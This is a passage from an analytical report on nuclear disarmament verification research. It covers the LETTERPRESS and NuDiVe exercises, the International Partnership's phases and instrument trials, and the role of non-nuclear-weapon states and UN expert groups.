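The National Nuclear Security Administration concluded from the programme that monitoring warheads and sensitive processes was technically feasible. It also listed difficult problems of secrecy, access and law, and found that plants' safety and security procedures were "not amenable to change". That finding is hard to reconcile with the UK–Norway proposal that hosts adapt their procedures for inspections. A purpose-built plant would not help verify warheads that passed through existing plants.

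The published results of the 2011 exercise are general lessons and do not include detection or false-alarm rates. They show that the two allies could carry out a complete monitored dismantlement, but give outsiders little basis for judging how well the monitoring would expose cheating. Plant thought the exercise had strongly influenced British research in the following years.

### LETTERPRESS

The United States, Britain, Norway and Sweden combined the two lines of work in the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. Smartt's *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS* describes a plan for a realistic exercise that the partners could repeat, using objects that resembled weapons but would reveal nothing about how to build one. Separate groups worked on management, the inspection protocol, the simulation, technology and training.

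The partners held the exercise, LETTERPRESS, over two weeks in October 2017 at RAF Honington, an air base in eastern England that once stored nuclear weapons. They used the base's surviving nuclear buildings, cases and containers from the retired British WE177 bomb, and realistic handling procedures. This let players from non-nuclear-weapon states work with authentic buildings and equipment, although the objects they inspected were not nuclear weapons.

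The scenario covered the withdrawal of weapons from deployment, a much earlier stage than the dismantlement rehearsed at Burghfield. Plant considered this politically important because withdrawal could be part of an arms control agreement long before nuclear-armed states were ready to eliminate their arsenals. The scenario also concerned the initialisation problem, since inspectors could start the chain of custody at the base.

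The four governments called LETTERPRESS the first multilateral exercise in verifying nuclear disarmament, in a statement quoted by Hiroshima for Peace's *Verifications of Nuclear Weapons Reductions*. They said they had learned about technology, procedures and running a multinational inspection team. One senior Swedish participant told Plant that they had never learned as much in any other fortnight.

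In *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation*, Benz, Allen and colleagues (2019) judged the multinational inspection body a success within the simulation and thought that both nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states had contributed, though they were assessing their own partnership's exercise. Plant wrote four months later that the partners' briefings had been very general and that they had not published a detailed report like those on the UK–Norway exercises. Other governments were therefore less able to examine how the players reached their conclusions, although LETTERPRESS was the more realistic exercise.

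According to Plant, the partners had originally planned to produce a model verification protocol, a set of detailed procedures that future negotiators could adapt. By 2018 they were offering only "model verification strategies". Plant suspected that Britain and the United States were more comfortable with this wording because a protocol would look closer to a real commitment. He had no direct evidence of their reasons, but his explanation fits the change, since a strategy could describe several ways to verify an agreement without specifying which areas a host would open to inspectors.

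The Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership still presented practical training as one of its main purposes. It promised other countries hands-on experience in its *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018), and ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017) had reported that many more exercises were planned. In 2019 Plant doubted that the partners would repeat LETTERPRESS, because it had been expensive and Britain's research budget was small. According to NTI, members of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification later visited Honington and heard from some of the players.

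After LETTERPRESS, the four countries divided their research between verification strategies and technologies, in a programme that Hiroshima for Peace describes as running to 2022. They later held another exercise, with about 40 participants, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, where a facility no longer in daily operation represented a plant for making and dismantling nuclear weapons. Styrkaar Hustveit of the Norwegian Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority said earlier exercises had concentrated on individual inspections.

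## What has the International Partnership worked out and tested?

The US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) launched the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification in December 2014. Any one inspection covers only part of a warhead's path from its missile to the final treatment of its fissile material, and the Partnership began by mapping the whole path. Its experts divided it into 14 steps and considered what inspectors might check along the way.

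| Steps | What the host does | What inspectors would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Takes the warhead off its missile or aircraft and stores it at the base | Left for later phases |
| 3–5 | Moves it to a long-term store and later to the dismantlement plant | Left for later phases |
| 6 | Stores it at the plant | Confirm that it is a nuclear weapon, seal its container and secure the store |
| 7 | Moves it to the dismantlement area | Check the seals on arrival, because they may not watch the move |
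| 8 | Takes it apart | Search the area before and after, monitor the exits and measure the containers that come out |
| 9 | Moves the parts to a store in the plant | Check the seals again |
| 10 | Stores the parts there | Secure the store and measure the contents periodically |
| 11–12 | Moves the parts to other sites and keeps them in monitored storage | Left for later phases |
| 13–14 | Moves the parts to disposition plants, which make the material unavailable for weapons | Left for later phases |

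### Why the Partnership started in the middle

In its first phase, from 2015 to 2017, the Partnership followed a single warhead through steps 6 to 10. IPNDV's *Phase I Summary Report* (2017) describes dismantlement as one of the most important and technically difficult parts of disarmament to verify. It is also where the inspectors' need for evidence conflicts most clearly with the host's need for secrecy. Perfecting verification of the other steps would have been of little use if dismantlement had proved impossible to verify.

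Three working groups wrote more than 50 papers. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom led the group on what inspectors should verify, Australia and Poland led the group on inspections, and Sweden and the United States led the group on technology. All three groups assumed that the warhead would arrive in a sealed container, that inspectors would not see anyone take it apart, and that the host would cooperate fully. Assuming full cooperation made the work manageable, but it meant that the groups mainly studied how an honest host could prove its honesty.

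Starting at step 6 also made the initialisation problem harder, because the inspectors would not have seen the warhead come off a missile. The groups proposed measuring the container for fissile material and explosives, and possibly comparing the measurements with a template.

The inspections group also proposed that a treaty with many members have a common protocol for all of them and a separate agreement for each plant. The plant agreement would specify where inspectors could go and what they could measure, and the treaty's executive body would approve how it applied the protocol. This would make it harder for a host to negotiate easier terms at its own plant, while allowing for differences between buildings.

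The technology group found that inspectors already had several ways to detect plutonium in a closed container, although all of them would need an information barrier. For uranium in a closed container, there was no suitable passive method (one that uses only the radiation the object itself gives off) for measuring isotopic composition or confirming a minimum mass. The earlier British, Norwegian and Trilateral instruments had also concentrated on plutonium.

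Explosives were even harder to detect, because inspectors could not wipe the contents for traces without opening the container, and existing methods of detecting explosives through its walls had limited sensitivity. The inspections group suggested that the container's total mass and centre of gravity might provide evidence of explosives, but expected hosts to classify both. The difficulty of detecting explosives is a serious weakness in a plan to verify dismantlement, because dismantlement means separating the explosives from the fissile material.

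Near the end of the first phase, participants spent a day walking through the five steps and discussing which methods they would use. IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* reports their conclusion that the available technologies and procedures "should make possible multilaterally monitored nuclear warhead dismantlement". The Partnership adopted this as the phase's main conclusion. It was a judgement by experts about methods they had mostly not yet tried, and it did not bind their governments. IPNDV acknowledged that information barriers needed more work and that the measurement options had yet to be proven in practice.

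The experts also accepted that inspectors would never be completely certain no material had gone missing, because they could not watch the dismantlement. They expected confidence to come from many checks that reinforced one another. That is reasonable if the checks fail independently. Three independent checks that each miss a diversion 10% of the time would all miss it only once in 1,000 attempts, but a single mistake that disabled all three would remove most of that protection.

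### From one warhead to an arsenal

Dismantling one warhead contributes little to disarmament if the state is hiding others or building replacements. In its second phase, from March 2018 to December 2019, the Partnership therefore extended its work to all 14 steps. According to NTI's *IPNDV Phase II Summary Report*, the new working groups dealt with declarations of nuclear weapons, reductions in their number, and the technology for verifying both. The phase also included five practical exercises and technology demonstrations.

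A declaration may misdescribe the warheads it lists or leave some out. Inspectors can check the listed warheads by visiting a declared base and counting, but to check for omitted ones they have to look in places where the host claims there are none.

The declarations group tried this in a table-top exercise in London in December 2018. The exercise took its rules from the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limits tanks, aircraft and other non-nuclear weapons and provides for data exchange and inspections. NTI's *IPNDV Experts Tackle 14 Steps of Disarmament Lifecycle, Test Theories and Methods* reports that the players could not settle how inspectors should choose undeclared sites for challenge inspections, or how they should check warheads already in containers.

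An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of sites matters. Suppose a host hides warheads at one of 200 undeclared military sites, and the treaty allows ten challenge inspections a year. Inspectors who choose at random have a 5% chance of visiting the right site in a year. If satellite pictures or other intelligence narrow the list to 40 sites, the chance rises to 25%. Better detectors would not help much, because they can find a warhead only at a site the inspectors visit.

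The reductions group also had to decide what it means for disarmament to be irreversible. Hege Schultz Heireng, a Norwegian member of the group, told NTI that countries generally agreed disarmament should be irreversible but had no common understanding of what that meant. The question matters most at step 14, because a state that keeps its plutonium in a usable form could later make new warheads from it.

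The third phase began in 2020 and used a scenario about an entire fictional nuclear-armed state. At first, one group played the inspectors, another played the host, and a third studied equipment. In June 2021, more than 40 experts from 13 countries spent four days online rehearsing the removal of a warhead from a road-mobile missile and its transfer to storage, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023(11) Nuclear Disarmament Verifications* (2023). Because the exercise was online, it could test the logic of the inspection plan but not the seals and detectors the plan relied on.

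After two years the Partnership reorganised the phase around two scenarios for the fictional state, Ipindovia. Switzerland and the United States' *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024), a paper for the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, describes the arrangement. In one scenario Ipindovia reduces its arsenal from 500 warheads to none, and in the other it keeps 500 under an agreed limit. Two further groups studied questions common to both, such as how inspectors' confidence changes when one verification measure replaces another and what equipment inspectors would need.

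Verifying the limit would be difficult even though nobody has to dismantle anything. Inspectors would have to account for weapons that remain in use, at bases the host still needs to protect, and one hidden warhead would put a host that kept exactly 500 over the limit. Elimination poses a different problem, because a few hidden warheads would matter much more if every other state had none.

By 2024 the Partnership had broadened its main conclusion. Switzerland and the United States wrote that the Partnership had identified "a substantial toolkit" for verifying limits on warheads as well as reductions and dismantlement. They also described the conceptual and technical challenges as significant and expected more development work. The Partnership has identified possible methods for most tasks, but it has not shown that inspectors using them together would catch a cheating state.

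### Measuring plutonium at Mol

Belgium organised the Partnership's main trial of measuring instruments in 2019, at the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre (SCK CEN) in Mol. The Belgian Foreign Ministry says about 30 experts took part. According to *A measurement campaign in support of technologies for disarmament*, they formed ten teams, which brought various gamma-ray and neutron detectors. The teams wanted to find out how well each instrument could detect the presence or absence of nuclear material, and whether it could tell weapons-grade from civil plutonium.

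The centre supplied unused mixed-oxide reactor fuel, a ceramic containing uranium and plutonium. Staff varied its quantity and isotopic composition and placed different materials around it to absorb radiation. *Neutron coincidence counters for disarmament verification* (2023) reports that the fuel contained up to 14% plutonium by weight, and that plutonium-239 made up as much as 93% of the plutonium. The plutonium in some samples was therefore close to the usual boundary for weapons-grade material.

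One of the instruments was a neutron coincidence counter. When a plutonium-240 nucleus splits spontaneously, it usually releases two or more neutrons almost at once, whereas many other sources release them one at a time. The counter records how often neutrons arrive close together, subtracts the coincidences expected by chance, and uses the remainder to estimate how much plutonium is present. This works better than counting all neutrons, because a host could raise the total with a different neutron source. A source that also undergoes fission, such as californium-252, could still imitate the signal.

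Other researchers simulated the experiments on computers while the teams took measurements. *Benchmarking Monte Carlo Simulations In The Context Of Nuclear Disarmament Verification* describes how they used three programs to follow large numbers of simulated neutrons through the fuel and the surrounding materials. If the simulations agree with measurements of known objects, researchers can use them to study arrangements they are not allowed to build, including ones more like a real warhead.

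The trial tested the instruments better than the cobalt exercises in Norway had, because it used real plutonium. But the plutonium was in reactor fuel, diluted with much more uranium, while a warhead's pit is dense metal that absorbs more of its own gamma rays. The experts also knew they were measuring well-characterised samples supplied by a cooperative laboratory. The trial could show which instruments were worth developing, but not how often they would identify a warhead or detect a fake. Belgium planned a second event on the same subject for 2023.

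### Two dismantlements at Jülich

France and Germany focused on step 8, the dismantlement itself. Their Nuclear Disarmament Verification exercise, NuDiVe, tested whether inspectors could confirm that nobody had diverted any fissile material. They ran it twice in the same building at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre.

About 30 experts from 13 countries took part in the first exercise, in September 2019, according to Global Partnership's *NuDiVe 2022 Exercise*. The organisers focused on procedures and on how the two teams dealt with each other. Afterwards, an independent evaluation team recommended more flexible procedures and complained that the adhesive seals took too long to apply and check.

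The second exercise ran from 4 to 8 April 2022 with experts from 11 countries. According to Universität Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*, the fictional state of Ipindovia had 1,000 warheads: 400 on land-based missiles, 300 on submarines, 200 with aircraft and 100 at its main nuclear weapons site. It had promised to cut the total to 500. The inspectors came from both nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states, and the scenario assumed that they had already monitored several dismantlements.

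The organisers left out the explosives because they could not adequately simulate a facility for handling them. The treaty accountable item was a warhead whose explosives the host had already removed, which the US Department of Energy would no longer count as a warhead. The exercise therefore tested whether inspectors could track the fissile material during the later stages of disassembly. It could not test whether they could verify the separation of explosives from fissile material, which defines dismantlement, or whether they could detect explosives, a task the Partnership had identified as one of its hardest technical problems.

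A radioactive source containing californium-252 and barium-133 stood in for about 50 grams of plutonium. The organisers noted that the source, which had also been used in 2019, had become slightly weaker, but its neutron output must have fallen by nearly half by 2022, because californium-252 has a half-life of about 2.6 years. If the comparison with 50 grams dates from 2019, the source's neutron output in 2022 was equivalent to that of about 25 grams.

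### The equipment

The inspectors relied on a portal monitor at the exit, a pair of columns containing neutron and gamma-ray detectors. It could detect 50 grams of plutonium if the plutonium had no significant shielding. A host trying to remove four kilograms in smaller amounts would need more than 80 trips, so shielding the plutonium would be a more practical way to cheat. Five cameras watched the rooms and one another, and adhesive seals covered doors, equipment and possible hiding places.

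The organisers added four technologies in 2022. A gamma-ray camera from Japan showed where radiation was coming from, so inspectors no longer had to direct a host employee to sweep every wall with a handheld detector. An electronic seal, of a type the International Atomic Energy Agency uses widely, passed light through a loop of optical fibre and recorded when anyone opened it.

To detect tampering with photographs and video, the host ran each batch of files through a mathematical function that produced a short code. Inspectors wrote down the code and passed it by voice to their colleagues in the office. If anyone altered the files before handing them over, running the function again would produce a different code.

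The fourth addition was the Trusted Radiation Identification System, a template instrument from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The host used it to confirm the warhead's radiation pattern before dismantlement and to record a new pattern for the container of fissile material afterwards, which would help inspectors recognise that container later. The new pattern could not show that everything from the original warhead was inside, because taking the warhead apart changes the pattern. Inspectors still depended on their searches, the portal monitor and an unbroken chain of custody to establish that.

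### How the inspectors lost the container

The players spent the first day and the next morning in training. The inspection began that afternoon with negotiations and a short site visit by two inspectors. On the third day the teams checked the existing seals, tested the cameras and portal monitor, and added more seals.

On the fourth day they searched the dismantlement room and the measurement room, confirmed the warhead's template and moved it into position. The host then pretended to take it apart. The agreed procedure required the teams to seal the container of fissile material first, in the dismantlement room, before moving anything. Instead they agreed to seal and remove the other containers first while an inspector watched the doorway. Those containers passed the portal monitor without setting off an alarm.

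The host's staff then suggested sealing the container of fissile material in the equipment room, because they wrongly believed that the electronic seal needed a terminal there. The inspectors agreed without asking their team leader. Nobody had searched that room for radioactive material, sealed its possible exits, or checked the trolley carrying the container.

More problems followed in the equipment room. One of its two cameras failed for a few minutes. The terminal for the seal also failed, and the host's technicians brought in a spare without declaring that anyone had authenticated it. When they applied the seal, only one inspector was present among several of the host's staff. The inspectors later pointed out that a staff member had leaned over the open container and might have removed something.

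The next day, the inspectors reported that they could not confirm the dismantlement had taken place without diversion. The host objected that an inspector had stood beside the container throughout and was confident that no material could have gone missing. It asked the treaty's commission to investigate. The inspectors replied that two of them had been watching when the camera froze, but that they might have been distracted, coerced or bribed.

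If inspectors applied that last argument consistently, human observation would be almost worthless. Their stronger argument was that moving the container had weakened several protections. The new room had not been searched, cameras covered it poorly, and too few inspectors were present to compensate. The Partnership had hoped to build confidence from many separate checks, but the unplanned decision to move the container affected most of them.

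The inspectors could not fix this later either. Repeating the room searches would not show what had happened while the container was open, and the new template recorded only what the container held after the gap. Universität Hamburg concluded that teams should prepare most carefully for moving and sealing the fissile material, because they can hardly correct a failure in those steps by repeating them.

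The evaluators described the organisers as disappointed by the verdict, which suggests that no diversion was planned. The exercise therefore tested whether inspectors would refuse to confirm an honest dismantlement when the evidence was incomplete, not how often they would detect cheating. They did refuse, although both teams described the atmosphere as cooperative. In Norway in 2009, by contrast, inspectors had counted the host's good behaviour among their reasons for high confidence.

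### Why the procedures failed

The organisers had tried to prevent improvisation with three levels of instructions, from a one-page flow chart to detailed descriptions of individual actions. But the pandemic had stopped the teams from meeting beforehand, as they had done in 2019, and some players were new to verification. Many followed the shorter checklist and missed details in the full procedures. The two documents also gave different limits on the number of people allowed in the controlled area, which caused repeated arguments.

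Poor communication made this worse. The host's staff used WhatsApp instead of the walkie-talkies they had been given, and inspectors inside the area sometimes had to send messages to their own office through the host. The teams also broke the rules at other points. At the inspectors' request, the host connected an unauthenticated storage device to a protected terminal, which could have allowed someone to tamper with the software.

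The four evaluators recommended always using at least two inspectors, because they thought no real inspectorate would let one work alone. They also wanted a controller who could intervene when the exercise went wrong and approve any departure from the procedures. This partly reversed the 2019 recommendation for more flexibility. A controller would make the exercise run more smoothly, but real inspections don't have one. The teams would therefore also need a way to stop work and consult their leaders.

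Verifying 500 dismantlements would also take a long time. The active part of the exercise took more than three days for one warhead, even though the cameras and portal monitor were already in place. At three days per warhead, one warhead at a time and 250 working days a year, inspectors would need six years. Experienced teams could work faster, and a plant could handle warheads in batches, but a real inspection would also have to include the explosives. Universität Hamburg records that NuDiVe 2022 alone required thousands of hours from its organisers and participants.

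### Who takes part

The Partnership's 2024 list contains 30 countries, including the Holy See, and also counts the European Union as a partner. Of these countries, the United States, the United Kingdom and France have nuclear weapons. Hungary, Nigeria and Romania are on the list but had not attended by the end of the first phase in 2017. Other members include Brazil, Indonesia, Japan, Kazakhstan, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates, so the Partnership extends well beyond the Western alliance.

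Russia and China attended the first phase as observers but did not join the second, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace, and neither is on the 2024 list of participants. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not on that list or among the participants IPNDV named in 2017. The Partnership therefore includes only three of the nine nuclear-armed states, and all three are NATO members.

The absence of Russia and China limits what the Partnership's exercises can show about future treaties. The players representing Ipindovia worked under restrictions that the partners had written and could draw on American, British and French experience. Russian or Chinese officials might refuse access that Ipindovia allows, or accept measurements that Western hosts would reject. The two countries have also had no share in designing the methods, although the Norwegian experts had considered such a share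 important for trusting an instrument.

Individual members pay for much of the practical work. The German and French foreign ministries financed NuDiVe 2022, and laboratories in Japan, Germany and the United States supplied equipment and operators. This spreads the cost and lets countries develop their own expertise, but it makes the programme depend on which governments are willing to host the next exercise.

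The United States and Switzerland marked the Partnership's tenth anniversary with an event in Geneva in June 2024. In their paper that year, they expected the third phase to finish at the end of 2025 and hoped to start a fourth early in 2026. Those plans predate the change of US administration in January 2025, so they do not show that the fourth phase has begun or that the United States still leads and funds the work. Outside government, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation has urged states to support the Partnership in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a project that Switzerland funded.

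## What can states without nuclear weapons contribute?

Most governments in the International Partnership have no nuclear weapons. Their laboratories supplied the plutonium fuel at Mol, the building at Jülich and several of the instruments. These governments could also help design the devices that measure real warheads and send inspectors to use them. Other countries would then find the results easier to believe, but more people would be working close to information that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to have.

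### The case for including them

If the nuclear-weapon states only inspect one another, everyone else has to trust their reports. In *NWS and NNWS*, a talk about the work with Britain, the Norwegian defence scientist Høibråten (2011) asked whether other countries should accept that. He argued that disarmament is the responsibility of every party to the NPT, because Article VI binds them all. States without nuclear weapons also have a direct interest in the outcome. Arbman points out in *Nuclear transparency from the perspective of the non-nuclear weapon states* that the nuclear powers' decisions about their weapons affect these states' security.

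These are good reasons for non-nuclear-weapon states to want a say, but Article VI does not give them a right to inspect. Heireng and Enger suggest that the International Atomic Energy Agency or another international body could oversee the work, though the Agency might need a new mandate. Secrecy would still be a problem, because such a body would probably employ many people from non-nuclear-weapon states.

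Much also depends on which states take part. Norway belongs to NATO, which declared in 2010 that it would keep nuclear weapons as long as anyone else had them. Heireng and Enger think membership gives Norway some influence over the alliance but may limit what Norway can do for disarmament. Governments outside the alliance may not find a Norwegian inspector of a British warhead much more reassuring than an American inspector.

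Non-nuclear-weapon states have relevant skills. Norwegian experts had inspected Iraq's biological, chemical and nuclear capabilities for the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Norwegian seismic stations detected North Korea's nuclear tests in 2006 and 2009. None of this work required knowing how to build a bomb. But unlike seismic monitoring, which a state can do from its own territory, inspecting warheads requires the host's permission to enter its plant.

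### What the Norwegian reviewers asked

Before joining Britain's research, Norway's study group reviewed it in two papers published in 2007. James Acton wrote one on information barriers, and Andreas Persbo and Morten Bremer Mærli wrote the other on Britain's reports to the NPT conferences. Persbo later co-wrote the report by Cliff and colleagues that describes the review, so the account comes partly from one of the reviewers.

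Acton thought other states would probably distrust these instruments because of the secrecy around them. Government scientists in nuclear-weapon states had studied information barriers intensively but published little, and had discussed them mostly among themselves. He wanted outsiders involved early, perhaps even in manufacturing the instruments.

Besides fake warheads, he considered real ones from which the host had removed some fissile material before the inspectors measured them. Scientists alone cannot decide how much missing material the test must be able to detect, because that depends on how much risk the parties to an agreement will accept. The joint instrument that Britain and Norway later built does not measure mass, so a warhead with half its plutonium missing could still produce a green light.

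In the second, more critical paper, Persbo and Bremer Mærli found the British work fragmented and thought that "technological opportunism" had partly driven it, meaning that the researchers sometimes started from the techniques they had instead of working out what an inspector would need to know. They also wanted more attention to people, including how poor training might spoil a measurement and how working together might build trust. The Initiative took up some of these points in its exercises and in the student study with King's College London.

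Their advice on choosing equipment has held up less well. They favoured simple, familiar technology and preferred passive measurements to ones that fire radiation at the object. These choices make an instrument easier to trust, but requiring passive measurements rules out beam methods such as the Princeton and MIT ones, which are better at detecting fakes. An inspecting party may therefore have to choose between a test it fully understands and one that is harder to cheat.

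### How the projects stayed within the law

Britain and Norway agreed to keep their work unclassified. They replaced plutonium with cobalt-60 in the first exercises and used a fictional bomb, treaty and weapons complex. They started with what Høibråten describes as the easiest task, verifying the dismantlement of one warhead out of many. This let them practise the procedures without discussing the size of a real arsenal.

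Reversing the roles, so that Norway hosted and Britain inspected, gave further protection to weapon secrets. A host that knows about weapon design can reveal secrets by what it chooses to hide. If British hosts had covered one object and left another in view, the Norwegians might have guessed which one mattered in a real weapon. Norwegian hosts did not know which objects mattered, so according to Cliff and colleagues they protected whatever seemed most worth protecting. Some risk remained, because a British inspector's questions could also hint at what was important.

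After the December 2010 exercise in Britain, Høibråten concluded that foreign inspectors should be able to enter a high-security site if both sides followed elaborate procedures. But the Norwegians left the exercise with little confidence in what they had learned.

The UK–Norway Initiative and its founders cite this record as evidence that states with and without nuclear weapons can work together without breaching Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The record shows that they can safely do unclassified research together, but it is weaker evidence that they could safely inspect a real warhead, because Norway never had access to one.

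### What the restrictions cost

Both governments came under scrutiny over whether they might pass on weapons knowledge, even by accident. Plant writes that neither side understood at the start how the other operated, and that concerns about security and proliferation affected everything they did. He thinks the early collaboration improved mutual understanding more than it advanced the technology.

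Britain's work with the United States moved much faster than its work with Norway. Between 2007 and 2010, Britain and Norway held two exercises and built a simple information barrier. In the same period, British and American scientists measured classified American objects, held exercises at weapons plants in both countries, and collaborated on information barriers, monitored storage, chain of custody and ways to prove that equipment was sound. The two countries' 1958 agreement permitted this work, and the NPT places few restrictions on exchanges between two nuclear-weapon states.

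The comparison overstates the drawbacks of including Norway. The British and American scientists had worked together since 2000 and could draw on American research from the 1960s, while Norway was starting from scratch. Involving more non-nuclear-weapon states would not necessarily slow British-American work, since the two programmes ran at the same time.

The restrictions also allowed the partners to share the information barrier project publicly, because everything in it had to be suitable for Norway to see. In 2016 they put the complete designs, computer code, performance data and studies of software authentication on a public website. Other researchers have since analysed the instrument, and the Partnership used it to start discussions, although Plant does not consider it central to later research. Britain and the United States published much less about their more advanced work. But the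 Quad, which also included non-nuclear-weapon states, never released a detailed account of LETTERPRESS, so including such states does not guarantee openness.

Even a jointly designed instrument would have to be tested on real warheads before anyone relied on it, and only people cleared to see the classified results could fully assess the test. Non-nuclear-weapon states would then have to accept a summary written by the governments whose declarations the instrument is supposed to check. Zero-knowledge methods might reduce this dependence if outsiders could test the principle on harmless objects, but the outsiders would still need assurance that it worked on a weapon.

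### Twelve countries in London

Britain and Norway presented their work to other governments at a workshop in London from 7 to 9 December 2011. Twelve non-nuclear-weapon states took part, and the United States sent experts in verification research. The hosts invited countries that had already shown interest and asked them to send people with practical experience, such as negotiators, inspectors and managers of sensitive sites. Several delegations also presented their own technical work.

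According to the hosts' report, delegates widely accepted that instruments both sides could trust still required "major technological development". They agreed that inspectors could never be completely certain if the inspected country limited their access, and they discussed but did not settle how much confidence would be enough. They also thought that a country's individual declarations would be easier to believe if it were more open about its whole stockpile.

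The delegates were less hopeful than some researchers about a purpose-built dismantlement plant. Such a plant might make inspections easier and avoid disrupting normal work, but many of the technical problems and secrecy rules would remain. The delegates thought the cost was very likely to be prohibitive, but they had not calculated it and had only discussed the possibility of a cost-benefit study.

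Delegates thought the Norwegians' excellent English had helped the Initiative. They suggested compiling a glossary because other partners might interpret the same word differently. Some warned that a real inspection could be more hostile than the cooperative scenario Britain and Norway had used. The delegates also discussed giving non-governmental organisations a role in inspections but reached no conclusion.

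The delegates agreed that involving non-nuclear-weapon states in inspections brought benefits and risks. Many of these states considered their involvement essential to making the process credible to other countries. They also recognised an obligation under Article VI to help develop verification. That goes further than the article's wording, which requires negotiations but does not mention research.

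This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hosts chose interested countries, wrote the report, and had a stated objective of demonstrating that cooperation with non-nuclear-weapon states was necessary. The delegates' doubts about cost, language and hostile hosts are probably more useful results, because they did nothing to promote the Initiative. Afterwards, Britain and Norway kept their own project bilateral but offered to advise anyone who wanted to start another.

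### Partners or diplomatic cover?

Plant warns that non-nuclear-weapon states may provide diplomatic cover for nuclear powers that do not share their aims. A nuclear-armed government can point to its work with Norway or Sweden as evidence that it takes disarmament seriously, while making no plans to let anyone inspect its warheads. Plant writes that Britain balances keeping its weapons with "plans – or at least the appearance of plans" for future disarmament, and that its verification research had not been directly linked to any of its reductions.

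Tom Plant oversaw the exchanges with Norway and Sweden while at AWE, according to the School of International Futures profile *Tom Plant*. He suggests that states without nuclear weapons make their cooperation depend on practical signs of commitment, rather than withdraw. Britain could, for example, explain which future agreements its research is meant to serve and under what conditions it might accept limits on its own forces. It could also design new warheads and plants with inspections in mind. When Plant wrote, Britain had promised only to consider how its new warhead assembly plant, MENSA, might help verify dismantlement in the future.

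The participating governments had made their case before Plant published his warning in 2019. At the 2011 workshop, Britain and Norway argued that joint research increased openness and gave every party to the NPT a way to contribute to disarmament. In 2015, one of their stated aims was still to promote discussion of how a non-nuclear-weapon state could take part in verification. These arguments explain what Norway gets from the work, but not what Britain intends.

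The closest thing to a later reply to Plant is *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (Vienna Group of Ten, 2024), a paper by an informal group of states active in the NPT. Despite the group's name, it had eleven members on the paper, including Norway, Sweden and Finland, three of the countries Plant had addressed. The group welcomed the Partnership, the Quad and the NuDiVe exercises as ways to develop credible measures and build skills around the world, but did not attach any of Plant's conditions.

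Learning verification skills may be the better answer to Plant's warning. A country that knows nothing about verification cannot tell whether its partner's research is leading anywhere. Plant thought that Britain's partners might eventually learn enough to judge whether it cared more about being seen to do the work than about doing it. Taking part could help them detect that they were being used, though they would still have to be willing to complain about an ally.

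### The United Nations expert groups

The small partnerships left out most countries, including two of the largest nuclear powers. The UN General Assembly brought more countries into the discussion by creating one group of governmental experts that met in 2018 and 2019 and another that met in 2022 and 2023. Russia and China, which had sent only observers to the Partnership, had experts in the first group.

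That group agreed that verification was essential to nuclear disarmament. It also agreed that all states could contribute to aspects of the work and that none was barred from developing methods, provided they respected their non-proliferation obligations. This mattered to non-nuclear-weapon states because it meant that nuclear-armed governments accepted them as legitimate researchers. But the group left governments to decide the role of verification case by case when negotiating binding agreements. The experts did not establish who would inspect, how close inspectors could get to a warhead, or what hosts would have to reveal.

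These general conclusions are typical of a group in which any expert could block the report. Plant described the group as more political than technical and did not count Britain's contribution to it as technical research.

The second group's task included considering a new body of scientific and technical experts, which would have given the UN a forum for more detailed work. The group adopted its report by consensus on 19 May 2023. A year later, the Vienna Group of Ten called the report a solid conceptual basis for "further practical work", but no UN technical body had yet begun that work.

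The Vienna Group's paper for the 2026 NPT review conference made fourteen recommendations on compliance and verification, all about non-proliferation obligations or the Agency's inspections of civil nuclear activities. Although the group supported dismantlement research, none of the recommendations asked the conference to do anything about verifying warhead dismantlement, partly because disarmament was not among the topics the paper set out to cover.

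### What the prohibition treaty leaves open

Many non-nuclear-weapon states have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which would need this research. A nuclear-armed state can join the treaty in two ways. It can join while it still has weapons, take them out of service immediately and destroy them under a binding, time-limited plan. Or it can eliminate its arsenal first, then join and cooperate with inspectors who check that nothing is left.

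The treaty requires an international authority to verify the elimination but does not name one. It also does not specify what inspectors may measure, how they should protect secret designs or how much confidence they need. At their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, the parties gave a state that joins while it still has nuclear weapons up to ten years to destroy them, with a possible extension of up to five. By their third meeting, in March 2025, they had still not designated the authority.

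The existing research applies much better to a state that joins while it still has nuclear weapons than to one that gives them up first. In the first case, inspectors could try to follow each warhead through dismantlement with the methods that the two programmes have practised.

If the state had already destroyed its arsenal, inspectors would have no warheads to measure and no chain of custody to maintain. They would have to examine records, former weapons sites and the remaining fissile material to check whether the state had hidden anything. An information barrier might help if they were checking stored pits, but most of the work would resemble the Partnership's studies of declarations and undeclared sites.

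The treaty's parties have drawn on this research mainly as individual countries and have not collectively adopted either programme's procedures. Kazakhstan, Mexico and the Holy See are also on the Partnership's list, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand joined the Vienna Group's endorsement of its work. The parties have also set up a scientific advisory group, whose members have included Sébastien Philippe, the Princeton experiment's lead author. The British, Norwegian and American governments, which paid for much of the research, have not joined the treaty.

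## What has the research achieved without a treaty to use it?

VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, wrote in April 2026 that the systems for identifying warheads were "somewhat mature" but that nobody had used one under a treaty. Supporters therefore credit the research with tools that a future treaty could adopt, knowledge of what goes wrong, trained people and lasting institutions, and better relations between states. The evidence is strongest for the knowledge and weakest for the tools.

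### Tools built for no treaty in particular

The UK–Norway information barrier is the best-documented tool. It recognised weapons-grade plutonium in the laboratory, its complete design is public, and Norwegian scientists have tried its algorithm on reactor fuel. In February 2016 Høibråten and Plant presented it to one of the Partnership's working groups in Geneva. These are all research uses, and there would be much better evidence that the design was useful if a government or an inspectorate built or adapted the instrument for a weapons site.

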